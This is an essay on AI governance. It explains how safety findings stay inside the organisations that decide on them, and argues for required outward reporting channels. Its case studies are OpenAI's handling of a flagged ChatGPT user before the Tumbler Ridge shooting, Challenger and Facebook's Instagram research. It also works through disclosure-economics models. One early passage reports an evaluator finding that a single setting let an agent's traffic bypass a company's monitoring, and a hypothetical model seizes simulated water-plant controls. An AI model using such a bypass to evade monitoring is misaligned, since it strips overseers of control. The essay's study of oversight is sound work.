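# Closed Oversight Loops in AI Governance and How to Design a Required Outward Channel for Safety Findings

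## What is a closed oversight loop?

Organisations that run dangerous operations usually have some people watch for safety problems and others decide how to respond. Examples include hospitals, airlines, nuclear plants and frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems. This ongoing cycle of watching and responding is an oversight loop. The loop is closed when the people who decide how to respond to a safety problem also control whether anyone outside the organisation learns of it.

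An oversight loop is closed, in the sense that matters for accountability, when no information leaves it. Engineers use "closed loop" differently, to mean a loop with feedback. A thermostat runs a closed loop because the temperature it measures determines what the heater does next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight of AI as a loop of this engineering kind, in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch what their intervention did. Oversight needs that feedback, but a loop can have excellent feedback and still let no information out.

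### The parts of the loop

Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model on a Friday. A week earlier, its safety team runs a last round of tests, and the model takes over the control software of a simulated water-treatment plant in six of twenty attempts. The previous model never managed it. The team writes up the result and recommends a month's delay.

The write-up is a finding, which is a recorded result that suggests danger or a broken rule, whether or not harm has occurred. The safety team belongs to the monitoring layer, which is the people, tools or outside evaluators that produce findings. The memo goes to the deciding layer, or decider, which is the person or body with the power to act on a finding or decline to. Suppose the decider in this company is a single safety officer, who can postpone the release, restrict it, order more tests, or let it go ahead. Doing nothing is also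 a decision, and Gaube and colleagues include it among an overseer's options.

If she releases the model on Friday as planned, her decision is an override, meaning that she didn't follow the monitoring layer's recommendation. (Writers on human oversight also use "override" for a person overruling an AI system's output, but here she overrules the people who warned her.) Someone may or may not record her decision and her reasons afterwards.

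A finding is different from an incident, which is an event that has caused harm or nearly caused it. Published definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a 2024 definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, that requires actual harm, and adds that near misses can be worth learning from too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) traces a broader wording, "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm", from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, to the OECD's later reporting framework. The water-plant result meets neither definition, because the plant was a simulation and the model has not left the company. Even a broadly worded rule requiring companies to report incidents would not cover it.

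*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a common kind of finding. In 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR discovered that changing a single setting let an agent's traffic bypass the monitoring entirely. This was a finding as soon as METR wrote it down, whether or not any agent had ever bypassed the monitoring this way.

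### Three powers

The safety officer in the invented company may hold three separate powers. She decides whether to act. She may also control whether a record exists and whether it includes the six successes in twenty or only the words "residual risk accepted". Finally, she may control who else hears, whether colleagues, customers, a regulator or the public.

Suppose an archivist whom she cannot overrule files the memo and her reply that evening. She cannot later claim that no warning came, but nobody outside the company knows there is anything to ask for, so Friday's release looks the same as it would have without the archive. Now suppose instead that she keeps control of the record, but a copy of the memo goes automatically to an outside safety office. She can still release the model and write a thin account of her reasons, but someone she does not control knows about the warning while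 there is still time to ask her about it.

The loop is fully closed when she holds all three powers. Control over who hears the findings matters most, because a complete and accurate archive can go unread for years.

OpenAI's safety framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, commits the company to document its internal advisory group's decisions and reasoning. It also lets employees request a summary of test results and recommendations, within limits for highly sensitive information. This commitment creates a record and lets more people inside the company learn of the findings, but by itself it doesn't require the company to tell anyone outside.

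Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) would go much further in *Who Can Say No?*. They want a company to write the record before it acts on a decision, and to include the evidence, any challenge, and the name of the person who decided. An independent supervisor would read the whole record and the public would read a summary. If someone overrode a warning, the record would name that person. Secrecy could cover the contents of a record but never the fact that it exists. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the proposal. The distinction between contents and existence still seems right, because a company has an obvious reason to hide how its model attacks a water plant and a much weaker one to hide that its own staff raised the alarm.

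An independent decider does not automatically open the loop either. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, propose that a team inside the company test each advanced system before the company starts using it internally, and report to a separate board that makes the final decision. Their design directs the board to share information with selected staff and government agencies, but leaves the board some freedom to judge what to share. A board of outside experts would probably judge better than an executive with a launch date. Yet if that board cleared a system against the team's advice and chose to tell no one, the loop would have closed around the board. (They also consider staffing the board from government agencies, in which case a government would at least know.)

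### When declining is right

An override does not by itself show that something has gone wrong, because the monitor can be wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a term from psychology for telling real signals from noise. A monitor must have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly, and it can fail at any of these steps. As a result, monitors miss real dangers and also report dangers that do not exist.

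Where real danger is rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even if the monitor is good. For example, a hypothetical safety team runs 200 tests a year, 10 of which involve a real danger. The team catches 9 of those 10, but it also raises false alarms on a tenth of the 190 harmless cases, which makes 19. The decider therefore receives 28 findings a year, about two thirds of them mistaken, and would stop work unnecessarily 19 times by acting on them all.

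The decider also weighs facts that the monitoring layer may not have. For example, the safety team may have tested the water-plant attack without a filter that will be on for every customer. Or the new model may fix a worse flaw in the one it replaces, so delaying its release would leave people exposed to that flaw for longer. A safety officer who releases the model for such reasons may be making the right call, even if something later goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge her by whether she disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing, not by the outcome. In their words, "A reasonable decision that turned out badly is defended by its record." They warn that judging by outcomes alone encourages surgeons to keep their death rates down by turning away the sick.

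Outsiders ought to worry about overrides they cannot see. Suppose two deciders each receive those 28 findings. One acts on the 9 real dangers and declines the 19 false alarms. The other declines the 9 real dangers because they are expensive to fix, and acts on the 19 false alarms because they are cheap to fix. Until something breaks, nobody outside can tell the two deciders apart. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that what AI companies publish rarely lets a reader work out "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". The careful decider also loses, since she cannot show that her overrides were sound.

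### What an outward channel is

An outward channel is a route for getting a finding to someone the decider does not control. The channel is required if a rule obliges people to send the finding through it whenever a stated condition holds, with no discretion to withhold it. This duty is called mandatory escalation. People often confuse an outward channel with a veto, voluntary publication, or whistleblowing.

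A veto would let the safety team, or an outside evaluator, stop the Friday release. An outward channel would still let the safety officer release the model, but an outside body would learn that her team advised against it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would find this too weak. They separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and they complain that at most AI laboratories today an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They propose a supervisor with the power to halt certain actions, because they think a report that can change nothing does not give anyone control.

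That objection is serious, and it is valid for an outward channel whose reports nobody reads. But a veto lets the monitor's mistakes stop work. With the numbers above, that would happen 19 times a year, whereas a monitoring layer with an outward channel would send 19 letters that turn out not to matter. The channel also leaves the decision with the person who can see the filter and the old model's flaw, and takes away only her ability to overrule a warning in private. A legislature could separately decide whether to give the outside body powers of its own.

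Voluntary publication puts information outside the loop, sometimes a lot of it, but the decider chooses what to publish and when. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure for outside assessments, from nothing, to a statement that an assessment took place, to a summary, to a detailed report. They also describe an exit clause, a contract term that lets the company block publication of the findings as long as it discloses the purpose and dates of the work. Such a clause may persuade a nervous company to let evaluators in, but it also makes bad findings the most likely to stay private. They note that even without an exit clause, there may be pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary on the grounds that it did no harm. They recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, that companies be allowed to redact only narrowly defined sensitive material, and that a company publish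 its reasons when it declines a recommendation. Publishing these reasons would make many overrides visible, but only overrides of outside evaluators' recommendations.

Whistleblowing can get a finding past an unwilling decider. Someone on the safety team could take the water-plant memo to a regulator herself, but she would have to choose to do so at some risk to her career. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) ties such disclosures to "exceptional circumstances", says that they may go to a company's board or a designated government body, and treats as an open question whether legal protections cover people such as contractors. Company policy may not reassure her much. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the policy for raising concerns in OpenAI's framework guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. A required outward channel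 doesn't rely on an individual's willingness to take that risk, because sending on a finding that meets the condition is part of someone's job. Stix and colleagues favour whistleblower channels but say that companies and governments should not rely on them alone. Charnock and colleagues want them alongside formal escalation, mainly for cases where there is no external route or the agreed one fails.

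### Who monitors and who decides

In a frontier AI company, the monitoring layer includes automated monitors that scan AI agents' activity and flag what looks harmful, safety teams that test models before and after release, and outside evaluators who do some of the same testing. In a few cases, these evaluators have recently worked from the company's offices. The deciding layer usually consists of the officer responsible for safety, the chief executive and the board of directors.

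The division is between roles, and Gaube and colleagues point out that a single person can fill more than one. If the head of the safety team also signs off releases, that person can receive a finding and dismiss it without passing it to anyone else. Even where the roles are separate, the decider commonly employs the monitor. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to approve a system early to meet a launch date. This pressure can weaken a finding before any decider reads it.

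Outside evaluators are less exposed to that pressure, but being outside the company does not make them an outward channel. An evaluator whose contract forbids reporting findings to anyone but the company is still part of the monitoring layer. Brundage and colleagues observe that when an evaluator works with confidential information, the company can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

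Reporting to the board is a harder case. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that a board can struggle to get an accurate view of a company's risks. He proposes internal auditors who report directly to the board and are separate from the staff who run the risks and the staff who manage them. This helps when a decision belongs to the safety officer alone, because she does not control the board and can no longer keep the water-plant memo from it. But the board can also decide about the release and keep the finding quiet, so the larger loop around the company stays closed. Charnock and colleagues describe escalating concerns from a senior safety employee to the board or another oversight body and then, for the most serious or unresolved concerns, to a government agency. Only the step to government is certain to take a finding outside the company,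 and they expect it to be difficult to establish while companies host evaluators voluntarily.

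## What has happened when findings stayed inside?

Outsiders usually learn of a closed loop only later, because people died or someone leaked the findings. The fullest example so far at an AI company is OpenAI's handling of a ChatGPT user who went on to commit a mass shooting in Canada. In two older cases, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and Facebook's research on teenagers, findings stopped at other points.

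### OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system at OpenAI flagged her account, and the company sent it to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canadian ministers that the reviewers had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell anyone outside the company.

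At the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" based on what it could see in June.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. She also injured about two dozen people. She had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company found this account only after her name became public.

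The Wall Street Journal first reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the flagged account and that some had wanted to alert the police. Outlets that summarised its story disagree about who made the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that leaders overruled the employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* and Christian (2026), in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, also attribute the decision to management, and Christian adds that an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute this. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, writes that the dozen employees debated the question and decided themselves not to make a report. All four rely on the Journal's story, so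 the three-to-one majority is weak evidence of who decided.

Lawsuits have since given a more specific account, which OpenAI denies. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. The plaintiffs say the team's head, Chris Lehane, probably made the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and denied that public relations had anything to do with it. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the statements Bond quotes, he does not say who decided.

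The loop was closed in either case, but this disagreement affects both who deserves the blame and whether a rule that sent every override to an outside body would have worked. The rule would have caught the decision if leaders overruled the investigators, but not if the reviewers persuaded themselves not to make a report, because then there was no override to send.

Van Rootselaar presumably knew that OpenAI had banned her, but no one who could have checked on her knew. Police had no reason to think a record of the ban existed, so they could hardly ask for it, and The Next Web noted in April that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they identify. OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative after the shooting, as the RCMP confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. The public learned of the June decision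 from the Journal.

OpenAI's defence is stronger than the outcome makes it look. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and many of them must write about violence without planning any. O'Leary said the company was weighing public safety against those users' privacy. The outside experts in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* shared that worry and urged caution when ministers threatened a reporting law.

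Even so, O'Leary told the ministers that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with hard cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under the new criteria.

She said the work with those experts began "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it probably started before the shooting. OpenAI could have reviewed old cases as it loosened the rule, and might then have looked at the June account again. O'Leary didn't mention any such review. A week later, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

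Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April and wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI's changes were voluntary and could be reversed by the company at any time.

### The lawsuits and the bill

By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in the United States from survivors, victims' families, the school district and the government of British Columbia. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company wants a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games. Mark Stacey,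 whose wife died at the school, cites a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI's lawyers answer that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

A win for Stacey would give AI companies a strong reason to report threats, since silence could cost them a lot of money. But courts enforce such a duty after someone has been hurt, and a company that expects no harm (as OpenAI apparently did in June 2025) would still keep the finding to itself.

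The lawsuits have also shown how hard it is to get the details out afterwards. OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It also tried and failed to block the release of the shooter's messages (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

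Canada's federal government has responded with Bill C-34. Geist (2026) explains in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill would ban social media accounts for under-16s and leave dozens of key issues to later regulations. It also covers chatbots. On 5 December it was still before a parliamentary committee and likely to change, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

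In its current form, Bill C-34 would not have required OpenAI to report the account. Chatbot companies would have to give a new Digital Safety Commission their criteria for passing dangerous chats to the RCMP, "if any exist", according to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying that it had none. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* adds that companies would have to publish their safety plans, including how often they notify the police. The commission could also issue guidance on when to notify the police, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*.

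Disclosing the detailed criteria could still have helped. In a blog post in August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI gave its general rule, that it might refer cases to the police if they involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. An outside expert who also saw what reviewers looked for in practice could have objected that attackers don't always spell out a target and a date, as the company itself concluded. The Epoch Times article objects instead that even the bill's mild disclosure rule goes too far. It predicts that the rule will encourage companies to hand over private chats that police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

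### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold and that morning was unusually cold. That June, the Rogers Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the accident, published a report with a detailed account of the evening before the launch.

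Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, heard the forecast and set up a conference call with NASA. They recommended in writing that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, attacked the reasoning. Thiokol then asked for a break to confer privately, which lasted about half an hour. During the break, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation against the views of their engineers. The Commission concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer".

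The engineers' case looked weak. One of the two worst leaks had followed the coldest launch, but the other had followed a launch at 75°F. People on the call compared only the damaged flights. When the Commission looked at all the flights, using records NASA and Thiokol already had, it found damage on every launch with the joint at 63°F or below and on only about one in seven of the warmer ones.

The warning had left Thiokol, but it stopped at Marshall. NASA's launch reviews went from the contractor to Marshall, then to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, and finally to Jesse Moore, who gave the approval at headquarters. Marshall's managers regarded the O-ring question as theirs to settle and considered it settled once Thiokol had changed its position. They did not tell Aldrich or Moore. Moore approved the launch without knowing that the contractor had first advised against it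 in writing, or that its engineers still objected. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that he and his colleagues would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Marshall also did not tell Aldrich and Moore that in 1985 it had placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage. The constraint meant that someone had to resolve or waive the problem before each flight, and Marshall's booster manager waived it six times in a row. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the waivers either, and the Commission found that no system required every level of management to consider launch constraints and waivers.

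Almost nobody outside this chain could have raised the alarm. The Commission was somewhat surprised that no one had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call. The story emerged within two weeks of the accident because Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had argued against the launch, spoke up at a closed session of the Commission.

One more phone call might not have saved the crew. The House of Representatives' science committee reviewed the same evidence later in 1986 and concluded that the underlying problem was not poor communication but years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol. The Rogers report partly supports that view. Headquarters had received a briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985, which the Commission judged detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but shuttles kept flying. Seven flights had already returned safely with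 heat damage to these seals, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan later coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people at NASA had come to accept such damage.

I read the two reports as compatible. Headquarters knew in general that the joint was a problem and tolerated it, but did not know that the people who understood the joint best had opposed this launch.

### Facebook's research on Instagram

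From about 2019, researchers at Facebook, now called Meta, surveyed and interviewed teenagers about how the company's app Instagram affected them. One internal slide from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The researchers presented their work to senior executives, who decided what to change in the app and what to tell the public.

People outside Facebook had some idea of what to ask for. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told a congressional hearing that research showed social apps could benefit mental health. That August two senators asked him for the company's internal research on young people. Facebook replied but did not hand over the studies, saying it kept such work confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

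The research came out a month later because Frances Haugen, a product manager who had left the company that spring, had copied thousands of internal documents and given them to the Wall Street Journal. She testified to the Senate in October.

Facebook objected that reporters had misread the slides. The "one in three" referred to girls who already had body image problems, not to all girls. On eleven of the twelve issues the researchers asked about, such as loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Some of the studies were very small, and none could show that Instagram caused the problems, because they relied on what teenagers said about themselves.

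These are fair criticisms of the evidence, but they don't justify keeping it from the senators, who could have had both the slides and the caveats. The argument about frankness is harder to dismiss. Researchers who expect their slides to appear in a newspaper may write blander ones, or their managers may stop commissioning the work. A duty to send findings out would have to account for these risks.

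### How the failures differ

OpenAI had a rule for telling outsiders and applied it in private. Even after it published the general rule in August 2025, nobody outside the company knew of this account, so nobody could object to its decision until after the shooting. A duty to report whatever meets the company's own threshold would not have required a report, because OpenAI concluded that the account did not meet it. Someone outside would have had to help set the threshold, or at least see the cases that fell just short.

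NASA already had a route to the top, but Marshall's managers used it to report the final answer without the disagreement behind it. Automatically sending Moore the contractor's first written recommendation along with the reversal would have fixed that gap without requiring anyone to judge whether the engineers were right. But Moore was also a decision-maker, and NASA would still have controlled whether anyone outside the agency heard about the disagreement.

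Facebook's researchers could reach senior executives, but they had no channel for reporting findings outside the company and no threshold they could argue a finding had met. There was no single incident to report, and the harm, if Instagram caused it, was spread thinly over a very large number of teenagers, so a law requiring companies to report incidents would probably have missed it. The findings would have reached the senators only if someone had a duty to report the research results themselves, and nobody did.

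### What cases cannot show

Each of these cases shows one way a finding can stay inside an organization. We can't tell from them how often that happens or how often it does harm, because people investigated only after a disaster or a leak.

Suppose a chatbot company's staff consider referring some accounts to the police in one year but refer none, and two of the users later kill someone. If the staff considered 10 accounts, one in five of those users became a killer, and the threshold for referral was indefensible. If they considered 100,000, one in 50,000 did, and referring every account would have reported 99,998 people who were not going to kill anyone. News coverage of the killings would be the same in both cases, and the public does not know which case is closer to what happened at OpenAI in 2025.

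Successful warnings are missing from the record as well. If Moore had postponed the launch to a warmer day and Challenger had flown safely, few people would have heard of the conference call, and some at NASA might have thought Thiokol's engineers had wasted their time.

A case also cannot show what a report would have achieved. The Next Web concedes that nobody can know whether the RCMP would have acted on a warning, or whether acting would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI has used this uncertainty in court. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports its lawyers' argument that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, with police officers, mental health providers and school officials. The lawyers have an interest in spreading the responsibility, but they may be right that other people also had chances to intervene.

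Knowing what happened in February 2026 also makes the June conversations look more alarming than they could have looked to a reviewer at the time, who had many other flagged accounts to get through. A fairer test would be to give independent reviewers a random sample of flagged accounts, without telling them what the users did next, and ask which ones they would have reported.

Solomon asked OpenAI to go back over a year of flagged messages, which would have provided some of the missing numbers if the company had published the results. Bill C-34 would provide fewer. As McCarthy Tétrault describes it, companies would disclose how often they notified the police, but that count would exclude the accounts that staff considered and decided not to report.

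## Why would a decider keep a finding to itself?

A company that delays a risky release bears all the losses from the delay, but if it goes ahead and something goes wrong, other people suffer most of the harm. This gives the company a reason to release and to keep quiet about any warning it received.

### Who pays for the harm

Let p be the probability that a danger leads to harm, H the size of the harm in money, and c the cost of preventing it. The expected harm is pH, so prevention is worthwhile for society if pH is greater than c. But the decider bears only a share s of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, so prevention pays for the decider only if s·pH is greater than c.

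Suppose the invented company whose new model took over a simulated water plant could fix the problem by delaying release for a month, at a cost of $50 million. If it releases the model on Friday instead, there is a 1% chance that someone uses it in an attack that does $20 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million, four times the cost of the delay. But the company expects to bear only a tenth of any damage, because victims would struggle to prove where the attacker got help. Its own expected loss is $20 million, so releasing leaves it $30 million better off than delaying. Delaying would be cheaper for the company only if it expected to bear more than a quarter of the damage.

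A company tends to bear a smaller share of the cost of bigger disasters, since it cannot lose more than it is worth. A company worth $100 billion would bear at most a tenth of the cost of a trillion-dollar disaster, however strict the courts are.

A company can benefit from keeping a finding private because outsiders who learn of it can increase the share of the harm that the company bears. If the public knew about the safety team's memo, victims could show that the company had ignored a warning, and customers might leave. Suppose the company would then bear 40% of the harm, or $80 million in expectation. It would prefer to delay the release, which would cost $50 million. If the memo stays private, the company can release at an expected cost of $20 million, so secrecy saves it $30 million. An outward channel can therefore change the company's decision from release to delay without giving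 anyone a veto.

These figures are hypothetical, and a real safety officer probably couldn't estimate p to within a factor of ten. She may also care about the victims for their own sake, which has the same effect as a higher s.

### Unravelling

Economists have a well-known argument that silence should not help the company much. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a box of apples. The buyer can see that the box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and cannot lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number.

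In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

The argument is called unravelling because silence breaks down step by step. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs too. The remaining silent students then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs, and so on down to the lowest average.

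Suppose everyone knew that every AI company runs the water-plant test before each release. A company whose model succeeded once in twenty attempts would publish the result so that nobody assumed the model had succeeded six times. A company with six successes would publish so that nobody assumed ten. Only a company whose model succeeded every time would gain nothing by publishing, so outsiders could infer that result from its silence.

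Grossman found that, under his assumptions, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying. If AI companies met those assumptions, a required outward channel would be pointless.

### Hiding among companies with no evidence

Milgrom assumed that a buyer can tell when a salesman is holding something back, and he suggested relaxing this assumption in later work. The assumption doesn't hold for AI companies, because outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run or whether it found anything.

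*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines a similar question about why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but would not change the company's future earnings. One of its explanations is that investors cannot distinguish a manager who has bad news from one who has no news.

A small version of his model shows how much a company can hide. Suppose each company's AI model has a safety level v, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (most dangerous) and 1 (safest). With probability q, the company holds evidence that reveals v. It can publish this evidence truthfully or say nothing. A company without evidence can only say nothing, and it cannot prove that it has none. Outsiders judge a silent company by the average safety of all silent companies, and every company wants outsiders to think its model is as safe as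 possible.

A company with evidence will publish only if v is higher than what outsiders would assume from its silence. So there is a threshold x, and companies with evidence keep quiet if v is below it. Among all companies, a fraction 1 − q have no evidence, and their average safety is ½. A further fraction qx have evidence below the threshold, and their average safety is x/2. The average safety of all silent companies is therefore

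[(1 − q)·½ + qx·(x/2)] / [(1 − q) + qx].

A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal x. Multiplying out gives

(1 − q)(1 − 2x) = qx².

Adding (1 − q)x² to both sides gives (1 − q)(1 − x)² = x². Taking square roots and solving for x gives the threshold

x* = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

The table shows what this means for 100 companies.

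| Probability of holding evidence (q) | Share of findings withheld (x*) | Companies with no evidence | Companies hiding evidence | Companies publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | worst 41% | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 0.75 | worst third | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.96 | worst sixth | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| 0.99 | worst 9% | 1 | 9 | 90 |

When q is 0.75, half of the silent companies have no evidence to disclose. Outsiders assign every silent company a safety level of one third. That is too low for the 25 companies without evidence, which average one half, and too high for the 25 that are hiding something, which average one sixth. As q approaches 1, fewer companies lack evidence, so those with something to hide have fewer to blend in with, and companies withhold almost nothing.

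If a rule made every company that holds evidence say so, without revealing the contents, the 25 companies hiding evidence could no longer pass for companies that have none. For them q would effectively be 1, and the unravelling would start again. A notice of a finding, meaning a message that a finding exists without its contents, could therefore achieve much of what full disclosure would. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) supports this with a model in which investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the less the firm withholds.

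Outsiders would learn even more from a notice of a safety finding, since a finding is bad news by definition. A company with a mild finding would be eager to show how mild it was.

Real companies are more forthcoming than Dye's model predicts, at least in finance. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) also reports many negative surprises in a sample of managers' earnings forecasts. The table illustrates how hiding works and is not an estimate of how much AI companies hide.

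### What could break the result

Unravelling depends on evidence that people cannot fake. Vagueness is not much of a problem, because a sceptical reader can assume the worst it allows. If the company writes only "residual risk accepted", the reader can suppose that the model succeeded in all twenty attempts. But scepticism does not help if the company reports one success when there were six, so someone has to be able to check the evidence and punish a lie.

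The recipient also has to react. Milgrom notes that his game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. He sets it aside because a buyer spending his own money would not ignore precise information. An overworked government office might ignore it. If nothing happens after a notice arrives, s does not change and the company loses nothing by staying silent.

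Even a diligent recipient can absorb only a limited amount of information. In a variation on Milgrom's game where the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, the salesman reports the most favourable pieces. If a company runs 200 tests a year and chooses ten for an agency to read, the agency should expect the ten most reassuring.

Findings often pass through several people before they leave an organization. *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (2025) shows that the full truth can get through a chain of people whose interests align, but may not if one of them wants the opposite outcome. A safety team's finding may therefore not get out in full if it has to go through the launch team.

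Publishing may also be costly. Suppose everyone knows the company has evidence, but publishing it costs the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale. A company at the threshold x then gets x − 0.1 by publishing and x/2 by staying silent, so x is 0.2 and companies withhold the worst fifth of their findings. But Bertomeu and colleagues show that if disastrous outcomes are common enough, silence can look so bad that every company publishes despite the cost.

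They also show that Dye's model is a special case of a model with random costs, in which a company without evidence is one that would find publishing infinitely costly. To apply this to notices, suppose that every company with a finding announces it, but a quarter of them cannot publish the contents safely, regardless of how serious the finding is. The equation is the same as before with q at 0.75, so among the other companies, the third with the worst findings can withhold the contents by claiming they are too dangerous to publish. A notice removes the excuse "we have nothing to report" but may leave the excuse "we can't tell you". Allowing a recipient to read the contents in confidence would remove the second excuse too.

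The notice should also say that there is a finding. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company discloses only that outside evaluators carried out a review, the public may take this as evidence that its practices are adequate. Many readers are not sceptical enough to wonder why the company has not published the results.

### Paying the monitor to keep quiet

A monitor has to produce a finding before the company can send it out or withhold it, and the company may be able to influence the monitor. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem with an owner, a worker, and a supervisor who watches the worker for the owner. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence about the worker, which he can hide but cannot forge. If the evidence would hurt the worker, the worker will pay him to hide it.

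If the worker would pay the supervisor not to report a finding, the owner can reward the supervisor for reporting it, but the reward has to be at least as large as the worker's payment. The owner can instead reduce what the worker stands to lose from a report, so that the worker would offer less to prevent one.

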